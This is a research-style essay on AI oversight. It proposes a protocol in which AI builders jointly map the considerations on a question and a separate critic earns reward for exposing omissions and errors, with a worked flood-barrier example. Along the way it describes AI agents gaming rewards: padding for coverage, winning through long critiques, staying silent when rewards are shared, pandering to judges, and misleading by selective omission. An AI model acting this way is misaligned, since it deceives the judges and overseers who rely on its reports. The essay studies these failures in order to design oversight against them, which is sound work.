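# Adding an omission-finding critic to AI debates that map considerations

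## Debate between AI systems, and maps of considerations

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, usually a person, and the system that convinces the judge earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still counts it among the field's primary approaches.

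A debate between AI systems ends with a winner, but on questions of value or strategy, where there is no known correct answer, the systems could instead work together on a map. The map is a structured list of the relevant considerations, with their weights and relations, for a reader to use in place of a verdict. Debaters look for each other's errors because finding one wins the debate, but the systems that build a map together, called builders, have no such reason to look for what it leaves out. One possible remedy is to add a critic, a separate AI system. Whenever the critic exposes a fault in the map, it gains and the builders lose. Researchers have tested several parts of this arrangement, but nobody appears to have published a test of the whole.

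### The debate game

In the simplest version, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge may be told, for example, to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. The debates happen during training. Afterwards, a user can just take an agent's opening answer, because an agent that has learned to expect attack should open with an answer that survives it.

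Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The agents continue until one of them can't think of another statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that announced the method, describes the passport as a flaw that "had not occurred to us". The judge could see that the passport mattered once Alice mentioned it, without having to think of it first.

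A single debate deliberately follows one line of argument. The full tree of points and replies about where to go on holiday (Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasant in summer, it is currently February) is far too large for a person to read. Strong agents each choose their best move, so the path they take is evidence about how the other paths would have gone. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is probably better by watching them play one game.

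Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, gives the idea a more exact form. Let q be the question and H a quick procedure that represents the judge. A judge working alone computes H(q). If one agent offers an answer x for approval, the condition for success is ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is some x the judge accepts. If an opponent can then make any reply y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that there is some x the judge accepts whatever the reply. Each further round adds a quantifier, and with enough rounds, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since they do not expect real training to reach perfect play. The opponent adds the "for all y", which requires an answer to hold up against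 every reply instead of only looking good to the judge at first sight.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected a model to stand in for them in most debates. A reward model learns from human judgments to predict how a person would rate a new output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, by trial and error, so that its outputs score higher with a reward model. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that raters may favour a response for its length, its persuasiveness or its agreement with their own views, and a model that learns from them may become more pleasing without becoming more accurate. Debate is meant to improve the ratings by letting raters hear an opponent's objections before they rate a response.

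### The honesty argument

The case for expecting honest behaviour from this game rests on four premises:

1. When an answer is flawed, the opponent is able to find the flaw.
2. The opponent gains by pointing it out.
3. The judge can recognise the flaw once someone has shown it.
4. A lie is harder to defend than to refute, so the liar cannot simply talk the flaw away.

If all four hold, a liar loses to a competent opponent, and training agents to win also trains them to be honest.

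Debate needs opponents of similar ability. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute, and they propose having one model play both sides to keep them even. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that it may be unrealistic to assume that the debaters are equally able and that one is truthful. Self-play answers part of that objection, but it does not help where the model has a blind spot, because both copies will have it.

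The opponent gains because the reward is zero-sum, and this gain weakens once the two sides can benefit together. Whether the judge recognises a flaw depends on how people judge arguments. Liu and colleagues found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and padding moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

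Irving and colleagues call it their central claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute, and they say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical matter. They tested debate on images of handwritten digits, using a small classifier as a judge that saw only six pixels of an image. With pixels picked at random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the games. Its share fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance. Neither agent could misreport a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal. This small experiment therefore tests misleading selection more than false statement.

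Evidence from language models is mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, first measured which side of a question each model favoured, then had the models debate. The models won more often when they defended the side they already favoured, which fits the claim. Yet when another model compared individual arguments in pairs, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. A dishonest debater can also escape refutation with an obfuscated argument, a chain of reasoning so long that neither side can find the error in it.

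There is some evidence that debate as a whole helps human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, before and after reading a debate about it. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition called consultancy, where a single AI adviser argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Having an opponent therefore seems to matter. There is reason for some caution about the size of the gain, because 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the judges who read debates started about ten points lower than those in consultancy, which left them more room to improve.

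Language models did worse as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The same researchers' review of earlier experiments also found mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave no consistent advantage over having the judge answer directly. This is roughly what the premises predict, since an opponent who knows no more than the judge has few flaws to reveal.

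### Why a winner is a poor product on questions of value

If the holiday debate goes perfectly and Bali wins, the verdict may be enough for one traveller who likes heat. It is much less useful to a couple who disagree about heat, because they can't learn from it that the result depended on whose preference counted.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expect disagreements of this sort to last. They think individuals and cultures would still differ about which actions are good even at reflective equilibrium, meaning the views a person would hold with full knowledge, unlimited time to think and no remaining biases. They advise that an AI system recognise such a disagreement, then either choose an action that is reasonable under every view or return the question to people for more deliberation. Either course requires knowing where people disagree and why, which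 a verdict does not record.

It is also hard to tell whether a verdict on such a question is good. Irving and Askell observe that debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, so there is no way to measure whether a debate reached the right answer. They also describe debate as an amplifier. It may make a judge fairer if the judge is willing to drop a bias once someone points it out, but a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it.

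The 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues hint at the second outcome. They used 145 questions without an agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook clashed with a debater's own view, the debater often switched to the side the judge would like. The judge in the actual debates was a language model told to stay objective. It judged each question 24 times, with different debaters and arguments, and picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior leanings strongly influenced its verdicts. It could also mean that some dilemmas have an easier side to defend, and the study used only one judge model, a fairly weak one. Either way, the arguments changed few verdicts, and a reader who saw only the verdicts would have learned little from the debates.

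Questions of strategy pose a different difficulty because they tend to depend on many weak pieces of evidence rather than one decisive fact. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a debate explores one line of evidence, while many judgments require several. They suggest that one agent summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They think this works when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but are unsure about other cases. Their proposal is already close to a map of considerations with a critic.

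### Maps and the builders who make them

A consideration is any fact, argument, interest or value that bears on a question. A map lists considerations, gives each a weight and records how they relate, such as when one counters another or matters only under some condition. The short map below uses points from Irving and Askell's debate tree for the holiday question. The weights are illustrative.

| Consideration | Favours | Weight | Relation to other considerations |
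|---|---|---|---|
| It is January, and Bali is much warmer | Bali | High | Holds only if the traveller prefers heat to cold |
| The traveller has no passport | Alaska | High, unless answered | Expedited service answers it |
| Expedited service can supply a passport in two weeks | Bali | High | Answers the lack of a passport |
| The traveller hates jet lag | Alaska | Medium | Medication and a long stay reduce it |
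| A business call would fall at an odd hour on the first day | Alaska | Low | Small beside the length of the trip |

The couple can now see that their disagreement about heat is in the first row and that the other rows are mostly logistics. But if the row about expedited service were deleted, a reader would rule out Bali, even though every remaining entry would still be true.

No map can avoid this risk by being complete. The full tree of arguments is too large to show anyone, so somebody has to choose which arguments to include. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) makes the related point that a correct verdict in a debate does not determine which true claims the agents present, how they frame them or in what order. Map builders have at least as much freedom in choosing and presenting claims. A single path through the tree had value as evidence because an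 adversary was trying to leave it, and map builders have no such adversary.

Systems that resemble map builders already exist. In *ARGORA* (2026), several language models assemble a graph of statements for and against a main argument. *Guided Sensemaking* (2026), which concerns AI agents in group deliberation, cites earlier work in which people and software together turn transcripts into argument maps.

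Builders can earn rewards without anyone winning the debate. A coverage reward is based on the share of relevant considerations that the map includes. A novelty reward goes to entries that add something new to the map, which discourages rewording. The ARGORA prompts include a similar instruction but don't attach a reward to it. A third reward could go to entries that answer objections. The grading rubric in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) includes whether an argument rebuts foreseeable counterarguments. A reward model could learn to score this, but no published work appears to have trained builders on such a score.

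Coverage and distinctness do have a test behind them, with a single model in the builder's role. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small language models to answer a question with a range of defensible perspectives. Leaving aside a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

R = α_cov · r_cov + α_uniq · r_uniq

where r_cov is the share of a reference list of perspectives that the response matches, r_uniq is the number of distinct perspectives in the response divided by the total number it offers, and the two weights stand at 5 to 1. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this reward averaged 47.2 out of 100 for agreement with the reference perspectives. GPT-5.4, a far larger model working from explicit instructions to give many viewpoints, averaged 39.2. The distinctness term turned out to be necessary.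 When Fu and colleagues removed it, coverage hardly moved, but the model's responses kept getting longer and repeated themselves more, which the researchers read as padding to collect coverage reward.

Recall is the share of the things worth finding that a search finds, and precision is the share of the things it reports that are correct. For a critic, recall is the share of the map's real faults that it exposes, and precision is the share of its charges, meaning the specific faults it alleges, that are correct. The coverage reward of Fu and colleagues measures recall against a list of perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed beforehand. Whether a builder includes a perspective missing from that list has no effect on its coverage reward. No such list exists for a new question of value or strategy.

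## The protocol: builders who cooperate and a critic who opposes them

Without a list of what a good map should contain, someone has to look for what is missing. A critic has a reason to do this and report what it finds, as long as its reward really conflicts with the builders'.

### What cooperation costs

In the simplest form of opposed rewards, one copy of an AI system answers a question and a second copy looks for flaws in the answer. If the second copy exposes a flaw, it gets a reward of 1 and the first copy gets 0. Otherwise, the first copy gets 1 and the second gets 0. This favours the second copy, because many things look like flaws but aren't. Letting the first copy reply reduces that advantage.

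In 2020, researchers discussing debate pointed out that well-meant changes can break this arrangement. Penalising both AI debaters for an inconclusive debate, or rewarding both for good proposals, can give one of them a reason to keep quiet, even though the same changes would probably improve an ordinary discussion between people. For example, a debater might spot a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would add 5% to the debater's chance of winning, but with a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

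Suppose the debater starts with an even chance of winning, and speaking up adds the extra 5% whenever the judge isn't confused. A win scores 1 and a loss 0. If a confused judge declares a draw, worth half a point to each side, the debater's expected score is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 for speaking up and 0.5 for silence. If both sides lose whenever the judge is confused, the expected score for speaking up falls to 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. Silence is then slightly better for the debater, so the judge never hears about a fatal flaw. Any reward the two sides share creates a similar trade-off between exposing a flaw and protecting the total reward.

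A little experimental evidence suggests that debate is sensitive to such changes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a critic attacked its solutions and a weaker model acted as judge. In preliminary runs that allowed draws, training with the critic worked no better than training without one. This result is only loosely related to the objection, since a draw can leave the sum of the rewards unchanged.

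The objection applies to debate as a way of checking whether an AI system's answer is safe. The person who raised it accepted that argument has other uses, some of which may call for rules that break this kind of debate, such as penalizing both sides for confusing the reader. Mapping is plausibly one of these uses, because builders who fought over every row would produce an unreadable map. But people will also rely on the map, so it needs checking. The hybrid therefore keeps shared rewards for writing the map and opposed rewards for finding fault with it.

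Agents trained with opposed rewards may still cooperate. Commenters on the 2020 argument pointed out that training may leave each agent pursuing some proxy for winning, and if the proxies differ, both agents may like the same outcome. Agents with exactly opposite goals can also cooperate when their beliefs differ. For example, if a man thinks a piece of food is chocolate and his enemy thinks it is poison, both want him to eat it. One reply was that debaters are normally copies of the same model, which rules out most such differences. That reply is weaker for a critic trained separately, but a critic copied from the builders would share their blind spots, so the designer has to accept some risk of either cooperation or shared blind spots.

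### Drafting the map

The protocol runs in a fixed order. The builders draft a map, the critic files charges against it, the builders reply or amend, and the judge rules on whatever is still in dispute. Rewards follow the rulings. The reader then receives the map with the charges, replies and rulings attached.

An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. A city must choose between building a flood barrier and paying the households in a low-lying district to move. Four builders see the question, a file of reports and survey results, and each other's entries. They produce this map:

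| Row | Consideration | Favours | Weight | Relation to other considerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The barrier would protect the whole district, including its shops and school | Barrier | High | Holds up to the barrier's design height |
| 2 | Floods may exceed the design height within 50 years | Moving | Medium | Limits row 1 |
| 3 | Over 20 years, the barrier would cost 300 million and the payments 360 million | Barrier | High | None |
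| 4 | Building the barrier would create 900 jobs for three years | Barrier | High | None |
| 5 | Home owners in the district object to leaving | Barrier | Medium | Larger payments might answer it |
| 6 | Households that move to higher ground are safe for good | Moving | High | Does not help those who stay |
| 7 | The barrier would take eight years to build, while payments could start next year | Moving | Medium | Matters more if a flood comes soon |

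Several agents working on one text can get in each other's way. *Assembling the CREW* (2026) describes one solution for a group of agents writing the related-work section of a research paper. Each agent picks the passage it is most confident about editing and reports a confidence score. If two agents pick the same passage, the one with the higher score edits it. Map builders could divide up rows in the same way.

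### Filing charges

The critic can read the question, the draft map and the builders' sources, and it can search for more sources, but it cannot read the builders' private reasoning. Kenton and colleagues likewise showed the judge and the other player only a debater's visible response. Access to sources probably matters a good deal, since debate has helped judges most reliably when the debaters could read something that the judge could not.

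Each charge alleges one fault, which must be of one of these kinds:

- **Missing:** a consideration that bears on the question has no entry on the map.
- **Misweighted:** the map has the consideration and describes it correctly, but gives it too much or too little weight.
- **Misrepresented:** the map has the consideration but gets its content wrong, for example by misstating a fact, attributing a view to the wrong people or recording a false relation to another row.

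The differences between the kinds of charge can be small. If the builders had listed the barrier's long-term upkeep with a weight of "low", the critic would have to call it misweighted. If they had written that the national government pays for upkeep when in fact the city does, the entry would be misrepresented. Sorting the charges is still worthwhile because they need different evidence. The critic can usually show that an entry is misrepresented by pointing to a source that contradicts the map, but to show that one is missing, it has to supply the new entry and argue that it belongs there.

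In the flood example, the critic files four charges:

| Charge | Kind | Correction proposed by the critic | Builders' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 stops at year 20, and upkeep after that appears nowhere | Missing | Add upkeep of 6 million a year from year 21 to year 60 | Contest: costs so far ahead count for less today |
| Building work would close a riverside car park for two weekends | Missing | Add, with low weight | Contest: true, but too small to matter |
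| Row 4 gives construction jobs too much weight | Misweighted | Lower from high to low, because the jobs last only three years | Concede in part: lower to medium |
| The objections in row 5 came from renters | Misrepresented | Replace "home owners" with "renters", and note that the payments go to owners | Concede and amend |

The charge about upkeep is material, which means that correcting the fault would change what a careful reader concludes or how confident the reader is. Forty years of upkeep come to 240 million. The builders are right that distant costs count for less, but upkeep still adds about 77 million in today's money after discounting at 3% a year. The barrier then costs about 377 million, compared with 360 million for the payments, so row 3 no longer favours it. The charge about renters is also material, because larger payments might satisfy owners who object to leaving but would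 not help renters, who would lose their homes while their landlords collected the money.

The car park is missing too, and the critic is correct to say so. But if the critic were rewarded as much for pointing out the car park as for the upkeep, it would soon fill the page with minor omissions. The reward for a charge therefore has to depend on more than whether the charge is true.

Short, separate charges are easier to judge than a general attack. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes OpenAI's experiments with human debaters in the second half of 2019. In free-flowing debates, dishonest debaters often ignored questions or pretended to misunderstand them, and judges struggled to keep track of which objections had been answered. Numbering the charges makes it easier to see which ones the other side hasn't answered. The charges probably need a length limit as well. When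 Kenton and colleagues let their critic write as much as it liked, it wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error.

### Replies, rulings and the reader's copy

The builders see every charge and its evidence, and they can amend the map, contest the charge or do some of each. This step has a precedent in the debate rules that Barnes and colleagues arrived at. Under those rules, a debater either cedes an objection, making it part of their own argument, or challenges it and stakes the debate on whether it is correct. Ceding corresponds to correcting the row in a map.

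A reply can also look responsive without dealing with the charge. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) examines exchanges between agents that propose scientific hypotheses and agents that criticise them. It uses a language model to classify the response to each demand as answered, conceded, partly addressed or dropped. The model is instructed to consider only whether the reply took up the demand, not who is right. Replies to the flood charges could be classified in the same way before the judge sees the charges. The builders' reply on construction jobs would count as partly addressed, because it lowers the weight halfway and gives no reason for stopping there.

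The judge sees the map, the disputed charge, the reply and the evidence each side cites. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to decide whether a claim together with the objection was "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. For a map, the corresponding question is whether the correction improves it. This is a smaller task than deciding between the barrier and the payments, but a charge of omission raises its own difficulties, which later rules on evidence and price have to address.

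The reader gets both the amended map and the record of the dispute, because the judge can be wrong, and on questions of value a reader may reasonably disagree even with a sound ruling. For example, a reader who cares a lot about local employment can look at the charge against row 4, see why its weight was lowered, and raise it again.

The record is harder to interpret where it is empty. Barnes and colleagues were unsure how much a judge should infer from the absence of an objection, compared with an objection that a debater had ceded or challenged. Readers of a map have the same problem, because a row with no charge against it may be sound, or the critic may have missed a flaw in it. If a consideration is missing and the critic has also overlooked it, the map has no row for readers to question.

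### Who gains and who loses

Let there be n builders. Let C_j be builder j's part of the coverage reward, and let E be the exposure payment, the net amount that the critic earns from the rulings on its charges. In the simplest version the payoffs are

builder j: C_j − E/n

critic: E

These rewards add up to C_1 + … + C_n, because the builders together lose exactly the E that the critic gains. The exposure payment is zero-sum, but the game as a whole is not, since a better map can raise every builder's reward without lowering the critic's. Suppose that each upheld charge in the flood example is worth one point, and that the judge upholds the charges about upkeep, jobs and renters but gives nothing for the car park. The critic then gains 3 points, and each of the four builders loses 0.75 from its coverage reward.

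Kenton and colleagues tested a reward of nearly this form. Their judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver received r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r. If six votes favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The rewards sum to 1 instead of 0, but this doesn't change how either side should play. Their solver had no coverage reward to offset the critic's gains, so the mixture of shared and opposed rewards remains untested.

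The critic must have no share in C, the total coverage reward. Suppose it received E + sC, where s is its share, and that exposing some fault would earn it p but lower C by d. It would then gain by filing the charge only if p > s·d. If s were one half, a charge that earned the critic 1 point but lowered C by 3 points would leave it half a point worse off, so it would do better to stay silent. This is the same problem as the debater's silence in the 2020 example, and it would be worst for the most damaging omissions. If s is zero, the critic gains from every charge that it expects the judge to uphold.

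Deducting the critic's reward from the builders' rewards also matters. *MADA-RL* (2026), a method for training small models to reason in groups, rewards critics for being right where the generators, the models that proposed the answers, went wrong. It doubles the difference between the critic's accuracy and the generators' average accuracy on the same question. This gives the critic a reason to look hardest where the generators fail, but its reward is not deducted from theirs. In the hybrid, the deduction of E/n is meant to make the builders search harder before the critic arrives.

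The builder who wrote a misweighted or misrepresented row could take all of that loss, but no builder wrote the missing row about upkeep. *Assembling the CREW* divides a shared reward by comparing the score of the finished text with the score it would have had without a given agent's contributions. This shows who added something useful, but it can't assign blame for an omission. Upkeep is missing from the map with or without any one builder's rows, so if the omission lowers both scores by the same amount, it doesn't affect the difference between them. If the loss is divided equally, every builder loses something for an omission, although each one's share is small when there are many builders. This matters less if the builders are copies of one model that learns from all of their rewards together.

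### One critic or several, once or every round

A critic that acts only once, on the finished draft, uses the least compute. The best evidence for this version comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), in which weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. On three of five pairings of models, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the model that gave the answer. The score averages how well the judge handled correct and incorrect answers. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. On those three pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94 to 99% of cases.

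The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also did less of their own checking when there was a critic. One of them did its own checking in 67 to 82% of the correct verdicts examined when it had no critic, but in only 16 to 31% when it had one. A single critique is therefore enough only if the critic notices more than the judge does and the judge checks the critic's claims.

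Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver answer the critic brought no advantage with their normal judge. When they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the judge was more reliable and the solver more accurate with a reply than without one. In both studies, the answers stay fixed while the judge considers them. But a map changes after the critic's charges, and an amendment can introduce a new fault, so at least a quick second look at the amended rows seems sensible.

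A critic could instead file charges after every round of drafting. It would then catch omissions before the builders based further judgements on an incomplete map, as they did in row 3 when they gave the barrier's lower cost a high weight. The critic could also challenge the way the builders had framed the question. Barnes and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack such an argument. The flood map assumes that the city must choose one option for the whole district. A critic who arrived at the end might correct all seven rows without asking whether the city could protect the centre and pay residents of the outskirts to move. However, if criticism is frequent, builders may leave the search for omissions to the critic, particularly if they lose little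 by conceding a charge.

Another weakness is that any one critic will miss things, which using several critics addresses. *Helping Figures Tell their Story! Paper-Grounded Video Generation Explaining Complex Scientific Figures* (2026) describes a system that writes narration for scientific diagrams and has four critics examine each draft independently. One checks whether the sources support the narration, and another looks for missing components and ignored branches. These roughly match the charges of misrepresentation and omission. None of the four critics is meant to catch a wrong weight.

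The benefit of adding critics depends on whether they miss different faults. If each critic finds a given fault with probability 0.4, and their misses are independent, three critics have a 1 − 0.6³ = 78% chance of finding it. Three copies of one model that overlook the same faults would have a chance close to 40%. They would also file many of the same charges. The critics would then have to share one reward for each fault, or the builders would be penalized for it several times.

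For a first trial, a single critique with one reply seems best, because it has the most supporting evidence and makes the results easier to interpret. If material omissions remained, adding a critic built on a different model would probably help more than adding another round with the same critic.

### The nearest existing system

No published experiment appears to pair builders who cooperate on a map with a critic whose rewards oppose theirs. The closest system seems to be *AgentDisCo* (Jin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which writes long research reports on questions without a known correct answer. A generator agent writes an outline. A critic scores it, lists key points the report should cover and writes search queries for each. The generator runs the searches and revises the outline, and the cycle repeats until the critic's score passes a threshold or the rounds run out. The critic may change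 or add key points, but its instructions discourage deleting them.

In one example, the question was how many elderly people Japan will have between 2020 and 2050 and what they might spend on clothing, food, housing and transport. The critic judged that the draft said too little about housing and asked for searches on what elderly people spend on it, and the generator revised the outline. The critic's objection works like a charge and the revision like an amendment, though there was no separate judge.

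On 100 research tasks, AgentDisCo scored 51.2 for comprehensiveness, compared with 49.5 for Google's research agent based on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference is small and is between two entire systems, so it is weak evidence about the critic's contribution.

In Jin and colleagues' protocol, both agents share one reward for the quality of the outline, although the paper calls their exchange adversarial. That reward comes from the critic's own score, so a critic trained on it could do well by scoring generously. To test the hybrid, researchers could run the same builders and critic on the same questions under two reward rules, one where the critic shares the builders' reward and one where its reward rises as theirs falls. They could remove known material considerations from the source file's summary beforehand, then count how many were still missing from each finished map.

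## How a charge of omission is judged and paid for

Opposed rewards improve the map only if the judge can recognise a sound charge and the critic earns more for finding more important faults. How hard these conditions are to meet depends on the kind of charge.

### What the judge can check

A missing consideration is hard to find, but anyone can confirm that it is absent once the critic has named it. The judge can see that upkeep is missing from the flood map by reading seven rows. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, the 2020 post that warned against shared rewards, relies on such flaws to argue for a second AI system.

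The dispute then turns to other questions. The judge may need the city's accounts to confirm that upkeep costs 6 million a year. If the builders argue that a row on the barrier's cost already covers upkeep, the judge can ask whether a reader would have learned about upkeep from that row. Mostly, though, the two sides will argue about whether the omission is material, as the builders did when they replied that distant costs count for less.

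A judge can check a charge of misrepresentation by comparing the map with evidence from outside the dispute. The survey file shows whether renters or home owners objected to leaving. When a row reports a view, the people who hold it can say whether the row states it fairly, though asking them takes time and they may prefer a flattering version.

Misweighting has no such standard. No document shows whether 900 jobs lasting three years deserve a high weight or a medium one. The judge can check a map for inconsistency, such as a high weight for temporary jobs and a medium one for the same number of permanent jobs. But a consistent map may still have the wrong weights for a reader with different priorities.

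### When the critic should file

Let the critic gain v when the judge upholds a charge, lose c when the judge rejects it, and get nothing for staying silent. The builders receive the c, so the exposure payment stays zero-sum. If p is the chance that the judge upholds a charge, filing it earns the critic on average

p·v − (1 − p)·c

This is positive when p > c/(v + c). With v = 1 and c = 0.5, the critic should file any charge that has more than a one in three chance of success. Other values of c move the threshold:

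| Loss from a rejected charge (c), with v = 1 | Critic files when its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |

If rejected charges carry no penalty, the critic does best to file every charge it can. If c is 2, it withholds some charges that are more likely right than wrong, and some of those will concern serious faults. OpenAI measured the same trade-off, between reporting false bugs and missing real ones, in CriticGPT, a model it trained to criticise computer code.

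The right value of c depends on how much each kind of error harms the reader. If a missed fault does harm m and a false charge wastes attention worth f, the reader wants the critic to file when p > f/(m + f). The critic's threshold matches this when c/v = f/m. Setting c at half of v therefore treats a missed fault as twice as bad as a false charge.

Penalizing the critic for rejected charges matters most when the map is good, because the critic then has few real faults to find and can earn more reward only by making doubtful charges. *Both eyes open* (2023) raises this concern about private regulators of AI companies. If regulators earn a bounty for each safety problem they report, they may fake or exaggerate problems, and they may have more reason to do so when the companies are trying hard to be safe.

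However, c deters doubtful charges much better than trivial ones. A true but trivial charge, like the one about the car park, carries no risk unless the judge rejects trivial charges as well as false ones.

Even then, giving every successful charge the same reward would discourage some useful ones. A critic with weak evidence that the barrier would push floodwater into the next district might give the charge a 25% chance of success. With v = 1 and c = 0.5, it would stay silent. If a fault that serious earned 3 points, the threshold would fall to 0.5/3.5, or about 14%, and the critic would file. This is a good reason to make v depend on how material the fault is.

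### Three ways to price materiality

In the simplest method, the judge rates each upheld charge, say from 0 to 10, and the critic receives that rating as its reward. This works for any subject, but such ratings tend to be erratic. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* observes that it is much easier to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla than to score vanilla out of ten. Judges would probably do better if they compared each charge with a few reference omissions that the designer had already rated.

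A fixed rubric removes more of the judge's discretion. It might award 3 points when a correction changes which option a row favours, 1 point when it changes a row's weight, and nothing otherwise. Judges should then agree more often, and the critic can predict what a charge will earn. The correction about upkeep would earn 3 points, because row 3 no longer favours the barrier. But the correction about renters might earn nothing, since their objections favour the barrier just as home owners' objections would. The rubric would then give no credit for showing that larger payments to owners can't answer the renters' objection.

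The third method measures how far the correction moves the judge's belief. The judge states how likely the barrier is to be the better choice, both before and after the correction. If support for the barrier falls from 70% to 55% when upkeep joins the map, the critic earns 15 points. Of the three methods, this one is closest to the definition of a material fault, because it directly measures a change in a reader's conclusion or confidence. It also works for considerations that nobody foresaw when writing a rubric.

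### Market making

The best-known scheme that pays for changes of belief is a variant of debate from Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*. It trains two models. A predictor, M, estimates what a person will think about a question at the end of the process, and an adversary, Adv, writes arguments to change that estimate. For a yes-or-no question, training runs as follows:

1. M states a probability p_t that the person will finally answer yes.
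2. Adv, which can query M, writes the argument that it expects to move M's estimate furthest.
3. M reads the argument and states a new probability, p_{t+1}. Adv's reward grows with the size of the move, |p_{t+1} − p_t|.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the estimate stops changing.
5. The person reads all the arguments and answers, and training adjusts M so that its estimates come closer to that answer.

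After training, users keep M and discard Adv. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, explains that a stable answer from M should account for every argument Adv could present.

The name comes from prediction markets. In such a market, a share might pay $1 if the judge ends up preferring to move the households. The shares cost 30 cents, because the judge's support for the barrier is 70%. A trader who knows about upkeep can buy some, reveal what the map left out, and see the price rise to 45 cents. The profit of 15 cents a share corresponds to the critic's 15 points. If any trader could do this and the price still doesn't move, probably nobody knows of an argument that would move it.

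Hubinger notes that the proposal resembles an earlier one by Katja Grace. In *how to buy a truth from a liar*, Grace suggests paying an untrusted informant each time the buyer's mind changes. The informant can hide evidence, but the buyer can verify anything the informant reveals. If the informant stopped while some hidden evidence would still change the buyer's mind, they would miss a payment, so the most profitable strategy leaves the buyer with the correct conclusion. Grace thinks this works even for questions about what one ought to do, and that the informant need not share the buyer's values. That is encouraging for maps about values, although the argument still depends on evidence the buyer can verify.

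The experimental evidence is slight. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) had one copy of a language model state a probability and another copy argue to shift it, without training either for the task. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, average accuracy rose by 2.7 to 6.1 percentage points between the first and final answers, depending on the model family. On questions about justice, the Qwen models gained 10 points, while the GPT and Llama models lost about 1.

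All the questions were binary and had known answers, and Gho and colleagues did not examine how the method performs when arguments are deceptive. Their stopping rule was also loose for this purpose. It counted the process as settled when the last three estimates were within 20 points of each other, so the process could have stopped just after a shift as large as the one from upkeep.

### Misleading additions and omissions that cancel

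Scoring the critic by belief shift rewards whatever moves the judge. The critic could truthfully report 240 million of upkeep and leave out that discounting reduces it to 77 million in today's money. If this omission lowered support for the barrier to 45% instead of 55%, the critic would earn 25 points instead of 15.

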